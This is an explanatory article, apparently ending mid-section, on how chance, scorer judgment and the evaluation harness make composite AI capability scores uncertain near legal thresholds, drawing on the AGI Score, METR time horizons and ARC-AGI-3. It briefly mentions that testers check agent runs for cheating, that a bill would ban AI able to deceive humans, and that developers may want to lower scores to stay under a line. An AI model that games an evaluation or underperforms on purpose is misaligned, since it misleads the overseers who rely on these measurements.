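# Measurement error and scorer discretion near a composite capability threshold

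## What is a composite capability bright line?

A composite capability bright line is a fixed value on a combined test score at which the law starts to treat an AI model differently. Testers give a model (the trained system behind a product such as ChatGPT) tests in several domains, and a formula weights the results and adds them into one score. A statute sets the score at which a duty, a review or a ban begins. There is no settled way to measure a model's general capability, as there is to measure a car's speed against a speed limit. The score depends on the choice of questions, the testing software, the testers' effort and the markers' judgment, and near the line a small change in the score can change what the law requires.

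### The terms

A *composite score* is a single number that combines weighted results from several tests or domains. A *bright line* is a fixed value at which a legal consequence starts, with no room for further judgment. The *trigger* is the legal rule that starts a duty, review or ban when a score reaches the line.

Any measured score is a sample, because the examiners could have asked other questions, the model may answer the same question differently on another run, and two markers may disagree about the same answer. The *true score* is the average a model would get over all the tests, runs and markers allowed under the rule. Nobody can observe it directly, and it is well defined only if the rule specifies which tests and markers are allowed. The *standard error* is the typical distance, due to chance, between a measured score and the true score. Statisticians use it to calculate a *confidence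 interval*, a range constructed so that, over many repeated measurements, it would contain the true score a stated share of the time, usually 95%.

Suppose a law sets its line at 80, and a model scores 78 on a test with a standard error of 2. The 95% interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, runs from 74.1 to 81.9. It *straddles* the line, meaning that the line lies inside it. Read literally, the rule is not triggered because 78 is less than 80, yet the measurement is quite compatible with a true score of 81. A second model that scores 74 on the same test has an interval from 70.1 to 77.9, which is entirely below the line.

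The same arithmetic gives the rate of legal mistakes. If errors follow the usual bell curve, a model with a true score of 81 will score below 80 on about 31% of tests. Each such result is a *miss*, because a model that is truly above the line is wrongly left outside the law. A model with a true score of 79 will score 80 or more equally often, and each such result is a *false alarm*. At a true score of 75, the chance of a false alarm falls to about 0.6%. Most models will usually be far enough from the line that chance doesn't matter, and the hard cases will fall within a few points of it. These figures rely on the standard error, which covers only chance. If every tester uses software that holds a model back, their results may agree closely on a number that is too low.

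### The AGI Score

A legislator could adopt an existing composite, such as the AGI Score. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues proposed it in *A Definition of AGI* (October 2025) to give a fixed meaning to "artificial general intelligence", whose criteria had kept shifting as AI systems improved. They define AGI as an AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", and they set that level at 100 on a scale from 0 to 100.

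The structure comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence. Psychologists built the theory over more than a century using factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. Hendrycks and colleagues take ten broad abilities from it and give each 10 points, so the composite is a plain sum. They then divide each ability's points among narrower skills. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has 4 points for induction, 2 each for deduction and for working out what other people believe, and 1 each for planning and for adapting to unstated rules.

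| Domain (10 points each) | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From recognising letters to understanding long documents | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | New problems that learned routines do not solve | 0 | 7 |
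| Working memory | Holding and updating text, sounds and images | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning new things and keeping them | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently and without inventing it | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Perceiving, reasoning about and making images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, voice, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
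| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Both models are OpenAI's, and the 30-point difference between them comes from seven domains. Reasoning, mathematics and hearing account for 19 of those points, while scores for speed and the two long-term memory domains are the same for both models. Each total is a single number reported without a standard error, and is based on task descriptions that anyone may apply and mark rather than on a fixed set of questions.

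In August 2026 the project's website, *A Definition of AGI* by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, still gave totals for only these two models. No 2026 model therefore had an official score, and the 57 does not show how current models would score. When they published that score, Hendrycks and colleagues thought a result of 100 was unlikely within the following year.

They also warn that their own total "could be misleading". In their example, a system scores 90 points overall but zero for long-term memory storage. It would have a form of amnesia, unable to carry anything from one day's work to the next, and the total would not show this. They recommend publishing all ten domain scores alongside the sum.

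The warning matters more for a legal trigger than for a research paper. A sum lets strength in one domain make up for a missing ability in another. With the line at 90, the law would treat a model that scores 9 in all ten domains the same as one that scores 10 in nine domains and 0 in the tenth, although the two can do very different things and presumably pose different dangers. Moving the line to 100 removes this problem, because a model then needs full marks everywhere, but creates another. One of the hundred points is for "pointer fluency", the speed and accuracy with which a system moves a computer mouse. A model that outdid well-educated adults at everything else on the list could still score 99 and fall outside the law because it was too slow or inaccurate with a mouse.

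The weights are a choice too. Hendrycks and colleagues weighted every domain equally to favour breadth, and they grant that other schemes could be reasonable. Based on their table, doubling the weight of long-term memory storage to 20% and shrinking the other nine domains equally would lower GPT-5's score from 57 to about 51, even with the same answers. A legislature that adopted the score would have to write the weights into the law along with the line. Otherwise, whoever controlled the weights could move models across the line by changing them.

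### Why a number appeals

In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, said that "AGI has arrived". Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described the release as the beginning of "the AGI era" and added, "For me personally, I do think we're there." As AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out, neither man named a definition, a test or a level of evidence. Both also lead companies that sell the technology.

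The published results alone could not settle the matter. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 97.6% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. The plain average of the three is about 70.5%, or 85.1% without AutomationBench. Unless people agree beforehand which tests count and for how much, they can get almost any overall verdict from the same results, and AGI Society notes that researchers have no generally accepted empirical test for AGI.

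Some researchers have tried to set the criteria for generality in advance. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies' claims, drew up a list of ten very different tasks with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. They proposed that completing at least eight would be strong evidence of generality, and Marcus pointed to the list in his reply to Huang. Marcus also co-authored the AGI Score with 32 others. The eight-of-ten threshold has the form of a bright line, though Marcus and Brundage attached no legal consequence to it.

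A legislator who believes that AGI is dangerous will find it hard to regulate if its arrival is a matter of an executive's personal impression, because courts cannot test an impression and developers cannot plan around one. If a number is published beforehand, developers know where the law begins and outsiders have something to check. These advantages make a composite appealing even to people who know its faults. But a composite still depends on judgment, which moves into the choice of tests and weights and into the marking, where fewer people will see it.

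### How close the law has come

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill in the US Congress that has not become law, comes close to setting such a line but does not set one. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders announced the bill as "forthcoming legislation" on 3 September 2026 in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The early summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines the systems to ban in two ways. One is a system whose cognitive abilities "match or exceed" those of people across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that "can easily be modified" to reach that level. The other is a system that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

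The summary contains no number and no test. It does not list the domains, define "broad range", or specify which humans set the standard. The wording about easy modification also means that a tester would have to estimate what a model could score after being modified, as well as what it scores today.

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the bill on 23 September. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that it covers a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, likewise describes a system that "exceeds" human ability. The definition seems to have shifted, since on these accounts a system that only matches humans is no longer covered. "Most domains" seems to call for a count, which requires a list of domains.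 On the list that Hendrycks and colleagues use, GPT-5 had full marks in two of ten domains and a total score of 57. A threshold based on the number of domains could classify a model differently from one based on the total.

The bill also bans any system with one or more of six "precursor" traits. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include the capacity to deceive humans, to modify its own functions and to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Another is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, but the bill sets no number for "greatly", which leaves its meaning open to argument. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, mostly because of AI's use in research. Reason's *Bernie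 Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion piece hostile to the bill, accepts that people could debate whether a doubling counts as "greatly". It argues that "automate" is not open to the same debate, because the sponsors have said that today's models can automate research. If that is right, the ban would already cover the leading companies' current models, whatever their composite scores.

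This wording matters because the penalties run to 20 years in prison for individuals, and the sponsors' summary adds a "corporate death penalty" for companies, a phrase that usually means forced dissolution. Reason reports that the criminal provisions cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In ordinary legal usage, recklessness means going ahead despite a known risk. If a future version of the bill added a numerical line, a developer whose score interval straddled it would know of such a risk, and a prosecutor could use the developer's own error bars as evidence.

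The bill does set a figure for one of its rules, a pause on advanced AI work until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is running and has set its rules. Stan reports that the sponsors define advanced systems as those trained with 10^25 or more computing operations. This is a bright line on an input. A developer can estimate the operations before training starts, and two engineers with the same records should arrive at nearly the same count. But the count is a poor guide to what the finished model can do, so a legislator might prefer a capability score, even though it is a much noisier measurement.

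Cappelletti reports that the bill faced long odds when its sponsors introduced it. In November, Casar called a narrower ban, on AI that designs and builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. An earlier bill sponsored by Senator Hawley, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), would require the Secretary of Energy to establish a federal evaluation programme for advanced AI.

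The AGI Score stops at 100, which means that a system matches a highly proficient adult. That would suit the phrase "match or exceed" in the summary of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act fairly well. But the definition in the bill as introduced depends on how far a system exceeds people, which the score cannot measure. Hendrycks and colleagues also treat superintelligence as a separate category, an AI that greatly outperforms humans in virtually all domains of interest. A drafter who wanted a number for the bill as introduced would have to extend the scale above 100, or else use a value at or below 100 as a warning that superintelligence may be near.

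## How much does a score change when the same test is run again?

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks an unlikely token. One different token early on can change the rest of the answer, so the same model can solve a problem on one run and fail it on the next.

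Testers can set the temperature to zero, which makes the software take the most probable token every time, but the answers may still vary. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, ran one request 1,000 times at temperature zero on a large open model and got 80 different completions. Servers process requests in batches, and the make-up of a batch slightly alters the arithmetic. With software that removes this effect, all 1,000 completions were identical. But forcing repeatable answers reduces a server's throughput by about a third, and the companies that sell access to models do not guarantee repeatable answers.

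### Two kinds of chance

*Run-to-run variance* is the spread in scores when the same model retakes the same test under the same conditions. *Item-sampling error* arises because a test includes only some of the questions examiners could have asked. Rerunning a test measures run-to-run variance but doesn't show how the model would have done on other questions.

For questions with a right or wrong answer, the usual formula for the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of right answers and n is the number of questions. For 100 questions at 80%, that is √(0.8 × 0.2/100) = 0.04, or 4 points, and the 95% interval runs from about 72 to 88. The error shrinks with the square root of n, so at the same score a standard error of 2 points takes 400 questions, and 1 point takes 1,600.

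The formula gives the total error for one run on questions drawn at random from a larger pool. It doesn't show how much of that error comes from the draw of questions and how much from variation between runs. Suppose model A is always right on 80 of the 100 questions and always wrong on the other 20. It will score exactly 80 on every rerun, but it might score 75 or 85 on a different 100 questions. Model B has an 80% chance of answering each question in the pool correctly. Its expected score is 80 on any 100 questions, but its actual score will vary by about 4 points from run to run. The standard error is 4 points for both models, but averaging over many runs of the same test would remove nearly all of it for B and none of it for A.

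This is also why setting the temperature to zero helps less than it seems to. Didenko and colleagues cite a true/false example from Miller, who worked out standard errors for model tests, in which lowering the temperature to zero raises the variance from 1/12 to 1/4. The figures fit a test whose questions have chances of success spread evenly between 0 and 1. At normal temperature, differences between questions contribute 1/12 and run-to-run noise contributes another 1/6. At zero, every question becomes a certain pass or fail, so the whole 1/4 comes from differences between questions, which repeating the test can't reduce.

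### What more runs can buy

Real models fall somewhere between A and B. To measure where, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, tested 16 models on 99 recent problems from LeetCode, a site of programming exercises. Each model attempted each problem five times with each of two wordings of the instructions, which made 15,840 runs in all. LeetCode's own software ran each program and accepted or rejected it, so the marking involved no human judgment.

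Zhou and colleagues write the variance of a model's average score as (B + W/R)/N, where N is the number of problems and R is the number of runs per problem. B measures how much the model's chance of success differs between problems, and W measures how much its result varies between runs of the same problem. More runs shrink only W/R, so they can reduce the variance by a factor of at most 1 + W/B compared with a single run per problem. Zhou and colleagues call this limit the variance ceiling.

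The median ceiling was 1.34, with a range from 1.05 to 1.71 across the 14 models whose settings were comparable. Because an interval's width is proportional to the square root of the variance, unlimited repetition would narrow the interval by 14% for the typical model and by 23% for the model whose results varied most between runs. For the typical model, repeating 100 problems indefinitely would give about the same precision as running 134 problems once. Doubling the number of problems would narrow the interval by 29%. Repetition helps less because most outcomes hardly vary between runs. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 79.7% of the problems.

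Five runs of 99 problems give 495 results, but using n = 495 in the formula is a mistake because five attempts at one problem carry much the same information. Zhou and colleagues found that pooling the results this way made the interval too narrow, by a median factor of 2.05, for a claim about new problems of the same kind. For a claim about these 99 problems alone, the interval was 1.96 times too wide because it counted lasting differences in difficulty between problems as noise.

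Suppose the legal line is at 80 and a model passes 84% of the 495 runs. Applying the two median corrections gives these intervals:

| What the interval is meant to describe | 95% interval | Position relative to a line at 80 |
|---|---|---|
| The same 99 problems, run again | 82.4 to 85.6 | Above |
| Pooled runs (wrong for either purpose) | 80.8 to 87.2 | Apparently above |
| New problems of the same kind | 77.4 to 90.6 | Straddles |

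A regulator who pooled the runs would be confident that the model's general ability at such problems was above the threshold, even though the data leave that in doubt.

After the same correction, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models on the study's leaderboard were too close to separate at the 95% level, including all of the top three. GPT-4.1 scored higher than the smaller GPT-4.1-mini in only 57% of the simulated resamplings. Both models in each pair faced the same problems, so an unusually hard set would have lowered both scores and left the gap between them roughly unchanged. A legal test compares a model's score with a fixed threshold, so a hard set would lower the score relative to that threshold.

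The best number of runs per problem depends on how much a new problem costs relative to a run. On these data, repetition becomes worthwhile once a new problem costs more than about 3.5 times as much as a run, which will usually be true of problems that experts must write and keep secret. Zhou and colleagues recommend two or three runs in a pilot, enough to estimate B and W, and spending the rest of the money on more problems. Didenko and colleagues report an analysis by Žatuchin that also supports limiting repeats. Going from 1 repeat to 20 raised a reliability coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365, where 1 is perfect.

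The 1.34 figure shouldn't go into a statute. It comes from one kind of task, at a temperature of 0.3, and Zhou and colleagues expect a higher ceiling on a test with more problems of medium difficulty.

### Repeat runs on other tests

For *Jais 3* (2026), a report on six Arabic-language models, the Jais Team ran each model three times on each benchmark, changing only the random seed, the number that starts the software's random draws. Almost 90% of the results varied by less than 1 point. On the largest tests, the standard deviation (the typical distance of a run from the average) averaged 0.2 points or less.

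The exception was AA-LCR-Ar, a test with 100 questions about long sets of documents. Its standard deviation averaged 3.1 points and reached 4.2 for one model, whose mean score was 66.3. Runs of 63, 65 and 71 would give that mean and standard deviation, and one of those three runs would cross a threshold of 70.

The size of the test explains only part of this. At these scores, the total error for 100 questions is about 4 to 5 points by the formula, so run-to-run noise made up roughly half of the total variance. That would imply a ceiling near 2, well above anything Zhou and colleagues saw. The exact share is uncertain because three runs give only a rough estimate of a spread. Still, repetition looks considerably more useful on this test than on short programming problems, perhaps because a long chain of reading and reasoning gives two runs more places to diverge.

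Singh and Vempati (2026), in *HEPTOOLBENCH 1.2*, found that the marking scheme also affects how much scores vary between runs. They ran ten models five times each on 28 tasks that involve preparing instructions for particle physics software. With partial credit, the standard deviation between runs averaged about 1.3 points out of 100. When they counted only full passes, it averaged 0.94 tasks, or 3.4 points, and one model's best and worst runs differed by three tasks, or nearly 11 points. One wrong entry in a critical field barely changes a partial-credit score but turns a pass into a fail. Of the 280 combinations of model and task, 49 passed in some runs and failed in others.

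Even so, the choice of tasks probably matters more here than random variation between runs. For a model that passes half of 28 tasks, the formula gives a total standard error of about 9 points, compared with the 3.4 points from reruns. If a composite used a test this small for one of its domains, most of that error would remain however many times the testers reran it.

### Long tasks and unreliable machines

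Many of the abilities that worry legislators appear in agents, which are models that use tools such as a web browser or a command line to work through long tasks in many steps. METR gives agents software tasks that would take a person anywhere from seconds to many hours, and runs each task six times. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

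That unstable share is larger than the roughly one-fifth that Zhou and colleagues found. The comparison isn't quite fair, because METR chose tasks near the limit of what GPT-5 could do, where results vary most. But a model that scores near a legal threshold may well face many such tasks.

Long tasks also leave more time for computer failures. METR estimates that its roughly 1,000 runs for one model should take about a day, but the process typically takes at least one to two weeks. Testers must restart runs when the software that runs the tasks breaks or a task needs fixing, and they must also review the results for cheating.

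The problem is milder in short tests. In the LeetCode study, 7.3% of runs failed for exceeding a time limit and 0.9% for exceeding a memory limit, and Zhou and colleagues note that these verdicts can differ between two submissions of identical code. Most of those programs were presumably just slow, so 8.2% is an upper bound on the share of runs that failed because of the machines.

Testers have to decide which failures count against the model. Singh and Vempati discard server errors and timeouts and rerun those tasks, but keep every completed answer, however bad. They also count responses that hit the length limit. Gemma 4 26B hit that limit in 20 of 140 responses and also had the widest spread between runs. Under a looser policy, a tester could raise the score by rerunning failures that looked like bad luck while keeping lucky successes. A developer hoping to stay below a threshold would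 instead have an incentive to lower the score. A legal test therefore needs fixed limits on time, memory and length, and a rule for restarts that nobody can change after seeing the score.

### An interval from 5 to 66 hours

METR summarises an agent's results as a *time horizon*. It fits a curve to the agent's success rate against the time human experts need for each task, then finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. An agent with a two-hour horizon should succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours.

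This estimate can become very imprecise when few of the remaining tasks are hard for the model. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the model had nearly saturated the test. If a model succeeds on most of the longest tasks, the results can show that its horizon is at least several hours but barely limit how much longer it might be. Thresholds of 8 hours and 60 hours would both fall inside this interval.

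In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It extended the test in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update includes far longer tasks than the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones. Longer tasks should narrow the upper end of an interval like Opus 4.6's, at least until models can complete those too. METR's update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

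Most of the width in METR's intervals comes from the sampling of tasks. In a March note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) put the effect of having only about 230 tasks at "often a factor of 2 in both directions". METR's move to a new suite in January is direct evidence that the choice of tasks matters, because estimates for the same models changed (METR, 2026). GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55% and that of Claude Opus 4.5 by 11%, while two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. METR replaced its testing software at the same time, so the new tasks may not account for all of the change. However, many of the old tasks stayed in the new suite, and a completely new set might have moved the estimates further.

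The published interval does not account for some errors. METR found that other reasonable curves would cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%. The human times are also uncertain, since METR often has only a few attempts from which to estimate them. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that including this uncertainty widens the intervals by 14%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3.

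The scale of hours is uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for an AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A fixed margin for error, such as "within a factor of two of the line", would cover a wider range of difficulty at some points on the scale than at others.

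A percentage score hides the same problem. At 98 right out of 100, the formula gives a standard error of only 1.4 points, and at 100 out of 100 it gives zero. Yet a model that fails 3% of the time would get all 100 right on about one attempt in twenty. Bowyer and colleagues have shown that bell-curve intervals are unsafe on small tests. These intervals are least reliable near the ends of the scale. A model near the top of several AGI Score domains could therefore have a total with small error bars even though its real ability was still very uncertain.

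### Which score should the law name?

The LeetCode intervals in the table above differ because they measure uncertainty about different quantities, and a statute has to specify which quantity it means. If the statute sets its threshold as a score on a named list of questions, the true score is the model's average over reruns of that list. There is then no item-sampling error, and a developer can make the remaining error as small as it likes by running the test more times. If the statute instead sets its threshold as a level of ability at a kind of task, the listed questions are only a sample and the wider interval applies.

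The narrow reading fits poorly with the purpose of the law, because nobody wants to ban a model for what it does on 99 particular programming problems. It still appeals to a court because it leaves fewer cases in doubt. A named list of questions can also leak into the data that developers train on, and the score then partly measures memory. The AGI Score has no fixed question list, so a law built on it would need the wider interval unless the drafters fixed a list themselves.

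A statute must also specify how consistent a model has to be. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The prompts come in families of four, with one original question and three close variants. The five best models got between 96% and 98% right on a single try. The same five averaged 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated runs and all the variants in a family.

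That stricter standard combines test-retest reliability (agreement between repeated runs of one prompt) and parallel-forms reliability (agreement between versions that should measure the same thing), which *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) treats separately. The drop is partly arithmetic, because a model with a 97% chance of answering correctly on each independent try has only an 88.5% chance of answering correctly four times in a row. To find weaknesses, Kelly and colleagues also kept only original questions that at least one model in a trial group had got wrong, so the gap would probably be smaller on an ordinary set of easy questions.

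If the threshold were 90, all five of those models would be above it on the single-try standard. On the always-right standard, they scored between 80.5% and 92.4%, so the law would cover some of them and leave out at least one. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) identifies the model that scored 92.4% as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

The right standard depends on which harm the legislature is concerned about. Consistency matters if the concern is AI that can take over people's work, because an employer can't hand a job to a system that fails at random. If the concern is help with a weapon, one success in several attempts may be enough to do the damage. Even the single-try average could then understate the danger, and scoring the best of several tries would measure it more accurately. A composite that covers both concerns might need different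 standards for different domains, and the statute would have to state each standard and the number of runs.

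## How much does a score depend on the prompt and the software around the model?

A language model on its own only takes in text and produces text. To play a game, repair a program or search the web, it needs software that carries out its commands and returns the results. This software is the *harness*, which many researchers call a scaffold. It also supplies the prompt, which is the wording of the task and instructions given to the model.

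Before each step, the harness gives the model the task, standing instructions, a list of tools and a record of earlier steps. It then sorts the model's reply into a final answer, a command or something malformed. It runs any command, adds the result to the record and starts the next step. If the record of a long task outgrows the amount of text the model can take in at once, the harness has to delete or summarise some of it. As Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, the model has no access to anything the harness leaves out, and it keeps nothing from one step to the next unless the harness feeds it back.

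### One model, 62.7% and 99.9%

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions, so a player must discover the controls, rules and goal by trial and error. The score depends on how few actions a player needs compared with human testers. ARC Prize, the nonprofit foundation that built the test, has published some of the games and uses a "semi-private" set for official scores.

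OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 both scored below 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, based on 160 replays, attributes the low scores to the models themselves. It reports that the models noticed what a single action did without working out the rules, mistook new games for familiar ones such as Tetris, and could finish a level without learning from it.

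In July 2026 OpenAI attributed much of the problem to the harness. Its newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had an official score of 7.8%. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind those moves, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part.

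OpenAI switched on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning between moves, and the other, called compaction, summarises old context instead of deleting it. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would score 48%. A model that loses its reasoning after every move could easily seem unable to learn, so the harness may also explain some of the failings that ARC Prize saw in GPT-5.5.

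OpenAI's new score of 38.3% is not directly comparable with Claude Opus 5's official score of 30.2%, because OpenAI's came from the public games. There is no reliable way to convert between public and semi-private scores. ARC Prize considers the public games harder, but Sol did better on them with the official harness (13.3%, against 7.8% on the semi-private games).

ARC Prize then added a second harness, the Provider Adapter, which uses the context features that a model's own developer has built. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the foundation tested it with both. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results on the semi-private set for each level of reasoning effort, a setting for how much a model works through before it answers:

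| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (cost) | Provider Adapter (cost) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) | 61.5 |

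With the adapter, reasoning effort hardly affected the score, and even with none, Astra scored 34 points above its best result on the standard harness. With the standard harness, the score mostly rose with effort, but Astra scored 35.2% with none and only 17.5% with low. ARC Prize runs each setting once, so chance may account for part of that difference. A model with its private reasoning switched off may also do more of its working in the visible notes, which the standard harness keeps. A tester can't assume that a higher effort setting always raises the score.

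Many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW's own launch coverage did the same. With the standard harness, Astra scores 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

A legal threshold set anywhere from 63 to 99 on this test would fall between Astra's two best scores. If the test made up a tenth of a composite, the choice of harness would change the total by 3.7 points. That is nearly twice the standard error of 2 points in the example with a threshold of 80.

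### Which score is right?

ARC Prize now reports both, clearly labelled, because it holds that they measure different things. The standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, with all the information needed to solve each game, and lets the model choose what to write down. This makes models from different companies easier to compare. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions.

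OpenAI argues that a test should match the way people use the model. OpenAI trains its models to use their earlier reasoning, and its products keep that reasoning, so a harness that discards it measures a system that OpenAI doesn't offer in those products. The comparison with people supports OpenAI, because ARC Prize's policy is to give human and AI test-takers the same procedure as far as possible, and people remember why they made their last move.

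According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet proposed ruling out harnesses that are made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. He would allow general settings if their developer did not build them for the test and every customer can use them. He conceded that different settings for different companies create "a potential parity issue", but accepted this as long as testers report the settings and the cost.

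The research group Epoch AI similarly argues in *Why benchmarking is hard* that a standard harness is usually enough for comparing models, but that finding out what the best systems can do requires using leading products such as Anthropic's Claude Code. It also warns that tailoring a harness to each model risks tuning the harness to the test.

A legal trigger compares one model with a fixed line, so equal test conditions matter less than they do for a leaderboard. If the law is about what people can do with a model, the adapter score is the better guide, since any developer who pays for access to Astra can use the same features. The wording on easy modification in the early summary of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would also support using that score, since changing two settings is surely easy.

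But the provider's own software may not get the best performance from a model either. TNW reports that Claude Opus 5 cleared every level of ARC-AGI-3 with a harness built by the chipmaker Nvidia. ARC Prize also tried Astra in a third harness that let it write and run its own code, and the model built maze solvers and other tools. ARC Prize attributes those results to the model and its tools together, because its human testers had no such help.

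### How common are gaps this large?

Zhang and colleagues collect several other large gaps in scores. On a 50-task test of repairing real software, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% with a harness designed for such work and 34% with a general-purpose one. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder test of the same kind, six leading models scored within 4.9 points of one another when they shared a harness. Changing the harness changed the score of one of them, Claude Opus 4.5, by 9.5 points.

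Other comparisons found little difference. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models with three coding harnesses on 50 tasks. Each model's success rate varied by at most 8 points between harnesses, and chance could explain most of that variation. However, one harness used about 40 times as many tokens as another for each task solved. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared those two commercial products with METR's simpler harnesses. Neither product gave a longer time horizon for the model it was meant for.

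The small gaps are between well-developed harnesses for the same kind of work. The largest seem to arise when a harness lacks something the task needs or the model learned to rely on. A regulator could therefore reduce this error a good deal by checking that the harness suits the model, but would have to repeat the check for each new model.

Stronger models may still depend heavily on the harness. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models with three harnesses on questions that require web browsing and file reading. Starace had predicted in advance that stronger models would depend less on the harness, but the largest gap between harnesses on the harder questions was 28 points, for Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest Anthropic model in the study. GPT-5.5's gap was 6 points. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that on one software test, published scores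 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranged from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the harness, while those for the later Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%. That comparison is less controlled, because the second range mixes two models and covers fewer harnesses.

The 28-point figure leaves out runs that hit a software defect, and counting those runs as failures reduces it to 14 points. The weakest harness for Opus on those questions also had a different web tool from the other two, so the tool may explain some of the gap.

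Small samples can also exaggerate the effect. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing only the harness moved GPT-4o's score on a customer-service test by 26.7 percentage points, or four of 15 tasks. Rerunning another model with nothing changed moved its score by two tasks.

Scores also depend on how the tester connects to the model. Epoch AI notes that the developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on a similar customer-service test between its own connection software and the industry's usual format. Epoch AI also found that some companies hosting open models cut answers short or returned empty ones. A rule that specifies the harness but not the connection would leave this source of error in place.

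### Wording and answer format

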